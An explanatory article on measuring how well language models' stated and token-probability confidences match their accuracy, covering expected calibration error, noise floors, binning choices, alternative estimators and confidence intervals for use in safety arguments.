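# Uncertainty in the measured calibration of language models

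## What a calibration figure measures and what a developer needs to know

Calibration is the match between how sure a predictor is and how often it is right. Weather forecasts are the familiar case: of all the days with a 30% forecast of rain, about 30% should turn out wet. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also attach a probability to each of its answers, and researchers call that probability the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, and so on for every level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

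$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration matters because nobody can check every answer. If a model's confidence is calibrated, a hospital could send every answer with less than 90% confidence to a doctor and estimate roughly how many of the remaining answers are wrong. Developers who test for calibration usually summarize the result in one number, and a developer who wants to argue that the hospital's system is safe will rely on that number.

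Many public reports on language models give no calibration figure. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found results on dozens of capability and safety tests but no calibration figure in any of them, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included one. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

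### Being calibrated and being right

A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a developer decide which answers to check, because right and wrong answers get the same figure. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) generalize this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They note that a rule that outputs a model's accuracy on a test as the confidence for every question has a calibration error of exactly zero, whatever that accuracy is. A very accurate model can also be badly calibrated, for example if it is right 95% of the time but attaches 60% confidence to every answer.

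A low calibration error is not evidence that a model is accurate, or that it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers measure the second property with a separate score, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence therefore scores 0.5, the same as one that assigns confidence at random.

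Calibration does not make a model's confidences consistent with one another either. Matta and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model a set of two-step questions, then gave it the second step alone with the answer to the first step filled in. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high as confidence in the whole question. It was lower on 31% of the questions, even with the best calibrated of the three methods they tried for extracting confidence.

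### Token probabilities and verbalized confidence

A model's confidence in an answer usually comes from either its token probabilities or its own stated estimate. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product tends to be lower for longer answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. The stated estimate, called verbalized confidence, is the model's reply when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80% sure". Some methods combine the two. For example, one method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads the token probabilities of the digits in the model's stated confidence.

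A calibration figure for a model's token probabilities is no evidence about the calibration of its verbalized confidence, or vice versa. Part of the reason, according to *Express Your Doubts* (2025), is that the two numbers serve different purposes. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. To get the most questions right, the model should give that answer every time, with probability 1, rather than 60% of the time. A token probability near 1 then reflects a good answering strategy, not certainty that the answer is correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that models' internal activations carry information about whether an answer is correct along one direction and about verbalized confidence along another, and that the two directions are almost perpendicular (a cosine similarity below 0.04). The internal correctness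 signal is not the token probability itself, so I would treat this finding as suggestive.

 The comparison that matters is the direct one, on the same answers.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's verbalized confidence or its answer probabilities are better calibrated. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that GPT-4's verbalized confidence was better on all three of their question sets. Its calibration error (0 is perfect) was 0.024 on trivia questions, against 0.078 for answer probabilities, and 0.350 against 0.445 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They had no access to GPT-4's token probabilities, so they estimated them by asking each question ten times. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found the opposite on average, with an error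 of 0.433 for verbalized confidence and about 0.31 for token probabilities.

Kim and Kang read the token probabilities of the same answers twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced them. The average error stayed at about 0.31 (0.309 and 0.308), but the average confidence rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the full prompt. In 8 of the 20, the switch changed which source looked better calibrated. A calibration figure therefore applies to a model together with one way of reading its confidence, including the wording of the prompt.

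### Twenty answers by hand

The usual figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight for bins that hold more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins and |*B*ₘ| the number of answers in bin *m*; acc is the share of those answers that are right, and conf is their mean confidence.

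Suppose a model answers twenty questions and attaches 50%, 70% or 90% to each answer, so that three bins are enough.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.16, so confidence differs from accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. Over all twenty answers, mean confidence is 76% and accuracy is 70%. That gap is only six points because underconfidence in the 50% bin partly offsets overconfidence in the other two. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so the gaps can't offset each other. If the model had given 70% confidence to all twenty answers, its ECE would have been 0, but its AUROC would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.5.

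A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here, the point for the 50% bin is at 75%, well above the diagonal, so the model is underconfident in that bin. The points for the 70% and 90% bins are below the diagonal, at 50% and 80%, so the model is overconfident in those. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents. The point for the 50% bin, which is furthest from the diagonal, represents only four answers.

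The RMS calibration error squares the gaps, averages them with the same weights and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. For the twenty answers it is 0.17. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, reports calibration in this form, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 problems in theoretical computer science, adopts its formula. Researchers do not always use the names of these measures consistently. Tian and colleagues say they square the gaps in their "ECE", so their numbers and Kim and Kang's may not be on the same scale.

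The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average, over all answers, of the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The twenty answers score 0.222, and the model that attaches 70% to everything would score 0.21, although its ECE is zero. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on training image classifiers, explains the difference by splitting the Brier score into the square of the RMS calibration error and a term called refinement, which is large when answers at the same confidence level are a mixture of right and wrong. For the twenty answers the two parts are 0.0295 and 0.1925, so most of the score comes from refinement, not calibration error.

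This makes a Brier score hard to interpret as a measure of calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses among four options with 25% confidence in each guess is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and scored 0.103, while a human volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105. The volunteer must have assigned confidence better to score so close to the model with fewer correct answers, but we can't tell from the Brier scores alone how much of that was better calibration.

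### The error in the test and the error in use

An ECE of 0.16 describes the twenty graded answers it was computed from. A developer wants to know how well calibrated the model is on answers that nobody has graded yet, and for those the measured error is only an estimate.

A calibration figure estimates the true calibration error on the test population, meaning all the questions the test could have drawn on. Guo and colleagues define this error as the expected gap between confidence and the probability of being right, and note that it can't be computed from a finite sample. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) defines a binned version of the population error separately from the sample error. The population version uses the probability that an answer falls in a bin, while the sample version can only use counts. For the same reason, the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers to read the E in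 ECE as "estimated".

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, observe that the measured error on any finite set of answers will probably be above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. They therefore compute an interval that should contain the true error with a chosen probability. If the interval includes zero, they argue, a provider can call the model indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the given test data. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a small test produces a wide interval, which can easily include zero.

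*New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for accuracy. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, which is more uncertain.

The true calibration error in deployment is the error over the inputs that the model receives in real use. It can be far from the error on the test population, even when the developer knows the latter exactly. Matta and colleagues describe calibration as a property of a model's confidences paired with a particular distribution of questions. Their proof uses the subset of questions that the model gets wrong, on which any model looks badly calibrated, so it shows little more than that calibration can differ between distributions. Tian and colleagues provide better evidence. Using GPT-4 and the same way of asking for its confidence, they measured calibration errors of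 0.024 on trivia, 0.201 on science exam questions and 0.350 on TruthfulQA. A developer who had tested on trivia alone would have reported less than a tenth of the error on TruthfulQA.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Because the claim includes the operating environment, the argument needs the deployment error. If the hospital's system passes on every answer with confidence above 90%, its safety depends on how often those answers are right for the patients who come in, but the developer's report gives only the error measured on a set of test questions.

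An average over all confidence levels may also be the wrong summary for that purpose. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the largest gap in any bin. In the twenty answers, that gap is 0.25, compared with an average of 0.16, and it comes from the bin with the fewest answers.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in the figure

A safety case has to account for the developer's confidence in the calibration figure, which is separate from the model's confidence in an answer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established method for working out how much confidence a safety case deserves, given the doubts that remain.

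A model can be confident in its answers when the developer has little reason to trust the measured calibration gap. In the 90% bin, the model got eight of ten answers right, a gap of ten percentage points. But a model whose 90% answers are right 90% of the time would get eight or fewer out of ten right in about 26% of such tests, so this gap gives the developer very little reason to conclude that the model is overconfident. With a thousand answers at the same 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, the developer could be nearly certain that it is.

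The measured calibration error can differ from the true error on the test population because the test had too few answers, because of the choice of bins, or because the answer key contains mistakes. The error in deployment can differ from the true error on the test population if the model changes after the test, for example through further training, or if it receives a different mix of inputs in use.

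## Image classifiers that were calibrated but did not look it

Much of what researchers know about how test size and binning distort measured calibration comes from image classifiers. An image classifier gives each picture a label and a probability, which is its confidence in that label. Researchers test its calibration the same way they test a language model's.

Guo and colleagues set the pattern for these tests. They sorted confidences into 15 bins of equal width and reported the ECE for 19 combinations of network and dataset, some with images and some with text. Most of the figures were between 4% and 10%. The worst, 16.53%, came from a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They then tried six methods of recalibration. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen using a separate set of labelled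 examples, before turning them into probabilities. It cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Temperature scaling and the 15 bins both became popular, but the differences between methods after recalibration were small. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 10,000 test photographs, the four deepest recalibrated networks all had calibration errors between 0.33% and 1.11%. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that their figures for one set of news articles, where the ECE was already below 1%, might depend on the binning scheme or how they had split the data.

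### A perfect model with a positive error

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating bias in calibration error estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of a 110-layer ResNet's confidences on CIFAR-10. For each simulated answer, they drew a confidence from the curve and made the answer right with that probability, so the true calibration error was zero. They computed the ECE on 200 such answers and repeated the test a million times. The measured error was systematically well above zero.

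The size of the measured error depends on which form of the error one computes. Roelofs and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy, as in the RMS calibration error. A rough calculation from their fitted curve, assuming 15 equal-width bins, puts the typical RMS figure near 7 percentage points and the plain ECE below 2. About 93% of the network's answers are confident enough to fall in the top bin. The difference comes from the other thirteen or so, which are scattered over the lower bins, often one to a bin. A lone answer with 60% confidence has a gap of 40 points if it is right and 60 points if it is wrong, and when squared, gaps that large dominate the RMS figure.

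In simulations with 5,000 answers, a perfectly calibrated model can still have a measured error of 2%. A measured error of 20% is probably close to the true error. Values in between are ambiguous. For example, on 200 answers, a measured error of 12% can correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences are distributed.

The bias can distort comparisons between methods because it doesn't raise every figure equally. It depends on the distribution of confidences, which recalibration changes. Roelofs and colleagues recalibrated ten trained networks in three ways: temperature scaling; histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on labelled examples; and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as confidence rises. They picked the best method for each network twice, once by the usual 15-bin error and once by their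 own less biased estimator. The two choices differed for three of the ten networks. This shows that a published ranking of recalibration methods can depend on the estimator, though not that the second choice was right each time, since nobody knows the true error of a real network.

### The noise floor

The error that a perfectly calibrated model would show on average, for a given test size and set of bins, is the noise floor. It is easy to derive. Take a bin with $n_m$ answers, each of which has probability $p$ of being right, and suppose the model's confidence is exactly $p$. The share of right answers in the bin will vary from test to test around $p$, with a standard deviation of

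$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}.$$

If the bin isn't too small, this variation follows a bell curve, and the average distance of a bell curve from its centre is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations. The average gap in the bin is therefore

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}.$$

Because ECE averages absolute gaps, these chance gaps don't cancel from bin to bin.

Suppose $p = 0.8$ and 200 answers fall into ten bins of 20. The average gap in each bin is 0.8 × √(0.16/20), or about 0.07, so the ECE is also about 0.07. With 20,000 answers, a hundred times as many, each bin holds 2,000 and the floor is only ten times lower, at about 0.007.

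For $n$ answers spread equally over $M$ bins, the floor is $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)M/n}$, so adding bins raises it. For $p = 0.8$ it comes to:

| Answers | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 3.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 5,000 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 20,000 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |

The floor is lower when accuracy is close to 100%, because $p(1-p)$ is then small. Even so, for a network that is right 95% of the time, noise can raise a 15-bin ECE on 10,000 photographs by up to about 0.7 points. The recalibrated CIFAR-10 figures, from 0.33% to 1.11%, are about that size, so they are weak evidence about which method calibrates best.

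The twenty answers in the earlier example had an ECE of 0.16. A perfectly calibrated model with the same twenty confidences would have had an ECE of about 0.12 on average.

Noise adds much more to the measured error of a well-calibrated model than to that of a badly calibrated one, so subtracting 0.12 from 0.16 does not give the true error. In a bin of 20 answers with 80% accuracy, a true gap of zero produces an average measured gap of 7.1 points. A true gap of 5 points produces 8.2, one of 10 produces 11.2, and one of 20 produces 20.1. When the true gap is near zero, chance variation in either direction makes the absolute gap bigger, but when the true gap is large, it raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it. This is why Roelofs and colleagues found the largest bias in the best-calibrated models.

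They also asked how large a true error must be for a test to reliably distinguish it from zero, if the test may wrongly flag up to 5% of perfectly calibrated models. With fewer than 500 answers, the true error had to be above 10%. Detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers. These figures come from simulated confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 and from one family of miscalibrated models, so they are only a rough guide for other cases.

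### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Binning can also understate calibration error. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 70% to 90% and holds 200 answers. The model assigns 75% confidence to half of them and gets 65% of those right, so it is overconfident by 10 points. It assigns 85% to the other half and gets 95% right, so it is underconfident by 10 points. Average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the bin shows no error.

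| | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 75% | 100 | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Confidence 85% | 100 | 85% | 95% | 10 points |
| Whole bin | 200 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Every answer's confidence is 10 points off, but the bin contributes nothing to the ECE because the two errors cancel. They cancel in the population as well as in the sample, so revealing them requires a narrower bin rather than a larger test.

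Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data this bias never makes the binned error larger than the true error, whatever the model or the bins. They also proved that for any fixed set of bins, and any model whose confidence varies continuously, there is a population on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. On that population, the model is overconfident on half of each bin and underconfident on the other half, as in the table.

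No one expects a real classifier to behave that way, so their experiment is more telling evidence. They took a network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and recalibrated it on 20,000 images. They used another 5,000 to place the bins and the remaining 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, the measured error was about 0.02. It rose with more bins, and they conclude that the true error is at least twice the 15-bin figure. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar.

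The noise floor in this test also rises with the number of bins. With 25,000 answers at 80% accuracy, the floor of the RMS error is about 1 point for 15 bins and 2.5 points for 100. A rise in the measured error is therefore evidence of hidden miscalibration only if it exceeds the rise in the floor.

Kumar and colleagues point out that when a model's confidence can take any value, its true calibration error can't be measured without assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, which nobody can verify in practice. If a model outputs only a limited set of confidence values, each value can have its own bin, so errors at different values can't cancel out within a bin. They prefer recalibration methods that output a limited set of values partly for this reason.

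### Choosing the bins

The developer therefore has two opposite biases to balance. Too many bins inflate the error with noise, and too few hide real miscalibration. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put both into one bound. For equal-width bins, the expected distance between the measured error and the true one is at most

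$$\frac{1+L}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{2M\ln 2}{n}}.$$

The first term accounts for the cancelling and shrinks as the number of bins $M$ grows, while the second accounts for the noise and grows with $M$. $L$ limits how steeply accuracy can change with confidence. If $L$ is 1, a one-point rise in confidence can change accuracy by at most one point. The best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers. With that many bins, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the same cube root, so a developer needs eight times as many answers to halve it.

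The bounds are numerically weak. With $L = 1$, the sum is smallest at about 13 bins for 200 answers and about 61 bins for 20,000. The bounds then guarantee that the measurement is accurate only to within 45 points and 10 points respectively, which is far larger than the errors being measured. These figures are for the worst accuracy curve that satisfies the assumption, and typical errors are much smaller. The useful result is that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers, so no fixed number such as 15 can suit every test. Futami and Fujisawa also confirm that the measured ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average.

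The placement of the bins matters as well as their number. Equal-width bins are simple, but they work badly when confidences are bunched together, as in the CIFAR-10 network with 93% of its answers in one bin. That bin holds so many answers that its noise is tiny, but it lumps together all confidences from 93% to 100%, while the lower bins are nearly empty. Equal-mass bins put their boundaries where the answers are, and they had less bias overall in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, equal-width bins even did worse as the test grew. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a larger test is more likely to put one or two answers into a previously empty bin, which is too few to estimate its accuracy well.

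Their own estimator, the monotonic sweep, chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next more confident one, then computes the ECE with the last number of bins before the fall. The idea is that a sensible model should be right more often when it is more confident, so a dip in accuracy is probably noise and a sign that the bins are too small.

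In the example of twenty answers, accuracy goes from 75% to 50% to 80% as confidence rises, so the sweep would not use those three groups as bins. With two bins of ten answers each, the accuracies are 60% and 80%, and the ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.06. Some of that drop comes from the wider bins averaging out noise, but some may come from real underconfidence at 50% cancelling overconfidence at 70%, and twenty answers are too few to tell.

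In the simulations, the sweep with equal-mass bins had no more bias than any other estimator, and its advantage was largest on small tests. It still has some bias for a perfectly calibrated model, where four bins or fewer would be best and the sweep tends to pick more. In the 2022 peer-reviewed version, Roelofs and colleagues name two reliable estimators, the sweep and a debiased estimator, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the measured error.

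### Measures without fixed bins

Some researchers have stopped using fixed bins. The best known alternative is smooth ECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, which replaces the bins with a moving average, so the result doesn't depend on where bin boundaries fall. Each answer has a residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. At each level of confidence, the method averages the residuals of nearby answers, using a bell curve to give closer answers more weight. It then averages the absolute values of the results.

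Smooth ECE sets the width of the bell curve automatically, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes. The width is chosen to equal the resulting error, so if the error is 5 points, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 5 points. Miscalibration that switches sign over a shorter distance than this still largely cancels out, as it does within a bin.

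Smoothing also leaves some noise. For a perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers spread evenly between 0% and 100% confidence, a rough calculation gives a smooth ECE of about 5 points, a modest improvement on the 7 points from ten ordinary bins. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) drew a reliability diagram with smoothing and with binning, and found that the two mostly agreed. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticizes smooth ECE plots for leaving out sharpness, which made it hard to compare the trade-off between calibration and sharpness in histogram binning and isotonic regression.

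#### Distance from calibration

Smooth ECE grew out of *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). The paper defines the distance from calibration as the average change in confidence needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. It uses this distance in place of the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

The motive for measuring the distance from calibration is that the true calibration error can jump when confidences barely change. A model that attaches 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right has a calibration error of zero. If its confidence drops to 49.9% on the right answers and rises to 50.1% on the wrong ones, its true calibration error jumps to about 0.5, because every answer at 49.9% is right and every answer at 50.1% is wrong. A binned ECE would be near 0.5 if a bin boundary at 50% separated the two groups, and near 0 if they shared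 a bin. The distance from calibration is at most 0.001, since moving every confidence back to 50% restores perfect calibration.

But this distance is hard to measure. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, although good approximations exist. The paper also proves that the number of answers needed to estimate the distance grows with the number of possible inputs, which is practically unlimited for a language model.

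A developer who looks only at confidences and outcomes can't determine the distance exactly either. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that this information determines a lower and an upper distance, and that the upper one can be on the order of the square root of the lower one. If the lower distance is 0.01, the upper distance could be 0.1 or more. Measures such as smooth calibration error approximate the lower distance.

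A small distance from calibration is also weak support for a safety argument when a decision depends on a sharp threshold. If the hospital accepted every answer with confidence above 50% and sent the others to a doctor, the nudged model would lead it to accept all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, even though the model's distance from calibration is only 0.001.

#### V-ECE

The most recent alternative, *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), returns to the average gap and estimates it by trying to correct it. It treats a model as miscalibrated to the extent that recalibration could improve its confidences. It fits a recalibrator on one part of the test answers and checks on the rest whether the corrections move the confidences in the right direction.

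The estimate of the unsquared error depends only on the direction of each correction. If the recalibrator lowers a held-out answer's confidence, the answer's score is its original confidence minus its outcome. If the recalibrator raises the confidence, the score is the outcome minus the original confidence. The estimate is the average of these scores.

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, and the recalibrator correctly classifies 80% as too high. A right answer scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and a wrong one scores 0.8. The average is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.10, which is the true gap. If the recalibrator had classified 80% as too low, the average would have been −0.10. If the model had been right 80% of the time, the average would have been zero under either classification.

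The estimate no longer has a noise floor, because chance variation in the held-out answers now cancels out on average. Instead, it is biased downwards. A recalibrator that guesses the direction of the error wrongly for some answers lowers the estimate, and no recalibrator can raise it above the true error on average. Berta and colleagues also prove that an unbiased estimator is impossible, even in the simplest setting they could devise. They replace negative estimates with zero, which reintroduces a little upward bias for models that are almost perfectly calibrated.

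To test V-ECE on real classifiers with known calibration errors, the researchers took the predictions of 176 two-class models on tabular data. They used another model to learn how accuracy varied with confidence, then drew new labels from the learned curve, which made that curve the true one by definition. The median true error was only 0.012. For the unsquared error, V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true value. It was about as accurate as ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, and a variant with a simpler recalibrator was slightly better than both. The estimators differed much more in how often they overestimated the error. Most of those that fit and evaluate on the same answers did so on 69% to 98% of the tests, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. For the squared error, V-ECE typically recovered only 37% of the true value.

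V-ECE tends to underestimate calibration error, so it is useful for showing that a model is miscalibrated. A safety argument requires a figure that the true error is unlikely to exceed, which V-ECE doesn't provide. However, it can estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which matters in the hospital because overconfidence is what lets wrong answers through.

### From image classifiers to language models

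The derivation of the noise floor uses only the number of answers in each bin and the chance that each is right, so it applies unchanged to language models. The bias figures from the image simulations depend on how the confidences are distributed, so they can't be reused for a language model. A developer can get the right floor by running the same kind of simulation with the language model's own confidences. The developer keeps the confidence of every test answer, marks each answer right at random with probability equal to its confidence, computes the ECE, and repeats this a few thousand times. The average ECE is the noise floor for that test with those bins.

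Language models often use only a few levels of confidence, especially when they state it in words. If every stated confidence is 80%, 90% or 95%, each value can have its own bin. This is the measurable case that Kumar and colleagues describe. Errors at different confidence levels can't cancel inside a bin, so only noise remains a problem. The noise is often smaller too. Suppose a calibrated model gives 200 answers, 150 at 95%, 30 at 90% and 20 at 80%. Its noise floor is about 2.4 points, compared with 7.1 if the 200 answers were split equally among ten bins at 80% accuracy.

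Standard bins can lose this advantage. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 98 right, and another 100 with 95% confidence and gets 87 right. Each group's accuracy is 8 points away from its confidence. Guo and colleagues define their bins so that a value on a boundary belongs to the lower bin. With ten equal-width bins, 90% and 95% are then in different bins and the ECE is 0.08. If boundary values go in the upper bin instead, the two groups share a bin whose mean confidence and accuracy are both 92.5%, and the ECE is zero. The choice makes no difference for a network whose confidences vary continuously, because almost no answer falls exactly on a boundary, but it can matter for models that state round numbers, because many of their answers do.

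Repeated values are also a problem for equal-mass bins. If 150 of 200 answers have 95% confidence, making ten bins of 20 requires putting answers with the same confidence in different bins, and the ECE then depends on the order in which the software lists them. The bounds of Futami and Fujisawa don't apply here because they assume that confidences vary continuously.

The monotonic sweep needs more caution. It assumes that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises, which Roelofs and colleagues justify for models trained to maximize the probability of the correct label. That justification does not cover the number a chatbot writes when asked how sure it is. Its answers at 95% may really be less accurate than its answers at 90%, and the sweep would merge the two groups as if the difference were noise.

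Token probabilities are closer to the image case. They vary continuously, so errors can cancel within a bin, and they can cluster near 100%, as the CIFAR-10 confidences did. Equal-mass bins and a simulated noise floor are a reasonable start for them. V-ECE might do better on a large test, but Berta and colleagues tried it only on classifiers for tabular data with at least 915 test answers each. A test of one or two hundred questions provides much less data for fitting a recalibrator.

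## Four language models tested on 100 questions

Many tests of language models have only a few hundred questions, and some have fewer. In an appendix to their paper on intervals for the calibration error, Sun and colleagues tried their method on such a test. They gave four open models the 100 multiple-choice business ethics questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered and stated its confidence.

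| Model | ECE with 20 bins | Significantly miscalibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 37.26% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.92% | No |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.02% | No |
| Qwen-3-14B | 7.20% | No |

An ECE of 13.92% looks like clear evidence of miscalibration. But for the last three models, the interval for the true error included zero.

### Five answers in a bin

If 100 answers are spread evenly over 20 bins, each bin holds five. The accuracy in a bin of five must be a multiple of 20%, so at 90% confidence even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 10 points. The average gap for such a model is 11.8 points at 90% confidence and 13.1 points at 80%. With evenly spread confidences, its measured ECE would be about 13%, so a measured ECE of 13.92% would be little evidence of miscalibration.

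The Qwen models' figures are lower than 13%, and 7.20% would be unusually low even for a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences. The models' stated confidences therefore probably fell into only a few bins, which lowers the noise floor. For example, a calibrated model that gave 60 answers at 95% confidence, 25 at 90% and 15 at 80% would have a measured ECE of about 4% on average. Sun and colleagues don't report how the four models' confidences were distributed, so the noise floor for each model is unknown.

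### An estimator built from pairs

Sun and colleagues don't use the ordinary ECE for their interval. They estimate the RMS calibration error, with a debiased estimator that compares pairs of answers in the same bin. With $u$ for an answer's residual (its outcome minus its confidence), the estimate of the squared error is

$$T = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{bins}} \frac{1}{n_m - 1} \sum_{a \neq b} u_a u_b,$$

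where $n$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and the inner sum covers every ordered pair of different answers in that bin.

The ordinary RMS error squares the average residual in each bin, which multiplies every residual in the bin by itself and by every other residual. The squared residuals are never negative, so they add up to a positive error even when the model is calibrated. $T$ leaves them out. If the model is calibrated, the product of the residuals for two unrelated answers averages zero, because positive and negative products cancel. If the model is 10 points overconfident, the product averages 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

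For five answers with 90% confidence from a calibrated model, the possible results are:

| Right answers | Probability | Ordinary squared gap | Estimate from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 or 0 | under 0.1% | 0.49 or more | 0.45 or more |
| Average | | 0.018 | 0 |

The ordinary squared gap averages 0.018 although the true gap is zero. The estimate from pairs averages exactly zero because its negative values offset its positive ones. It corrects only for noise, so overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin still cancel. A bin with a single answer contributes nothing because it has no pairs.

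### How the interval handles zero

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value, so the developer also needs to know its spread. This is difficult because the spread depends on whether the model is calibrated.

Suppose a measured gap is usually within 2 points of the true gap. For a calibrated model, whose true gap is zero, the square of the measured gap lies between 0 and 0.0004. For a miscalibrated model with a true gap of 10 points, the measured gap lies between 8 and 12 points and its square between 0.0064 and 0.0144, a range 20 times as wide. With four times as many answers, the measured gap is usually within 1 point of the true gap. The range of the square is then a quarter as wide for the calibrated model but only half as wide for the miscalibrated one.

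Sun and colleagues prove that $T$ behaves in the same way. Its spread shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for a calibrated model and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a miscalibrated one. The developer doesn't know which kind of model is under test, so the method uses both formulas. It builds an interval around $T$ with the formula for miscalibrated models, and adjusts the lower end so that it can't be negative. It then decides separately whether zero belongs in the interval. For a 90% interval, zero belongs if

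$$T < \frac{1.28\,\sigma_0}{n\sqrt{w}}, \qquad \sigma_0^2 = 2\int p^2(1-p)^2\,dp.$$

Here $w$ is the width of a bin, and the integral runs over the possible confidences, from 25% to 100% when there are four options. The square roots of the two endpoints give an interval for the RMS error.

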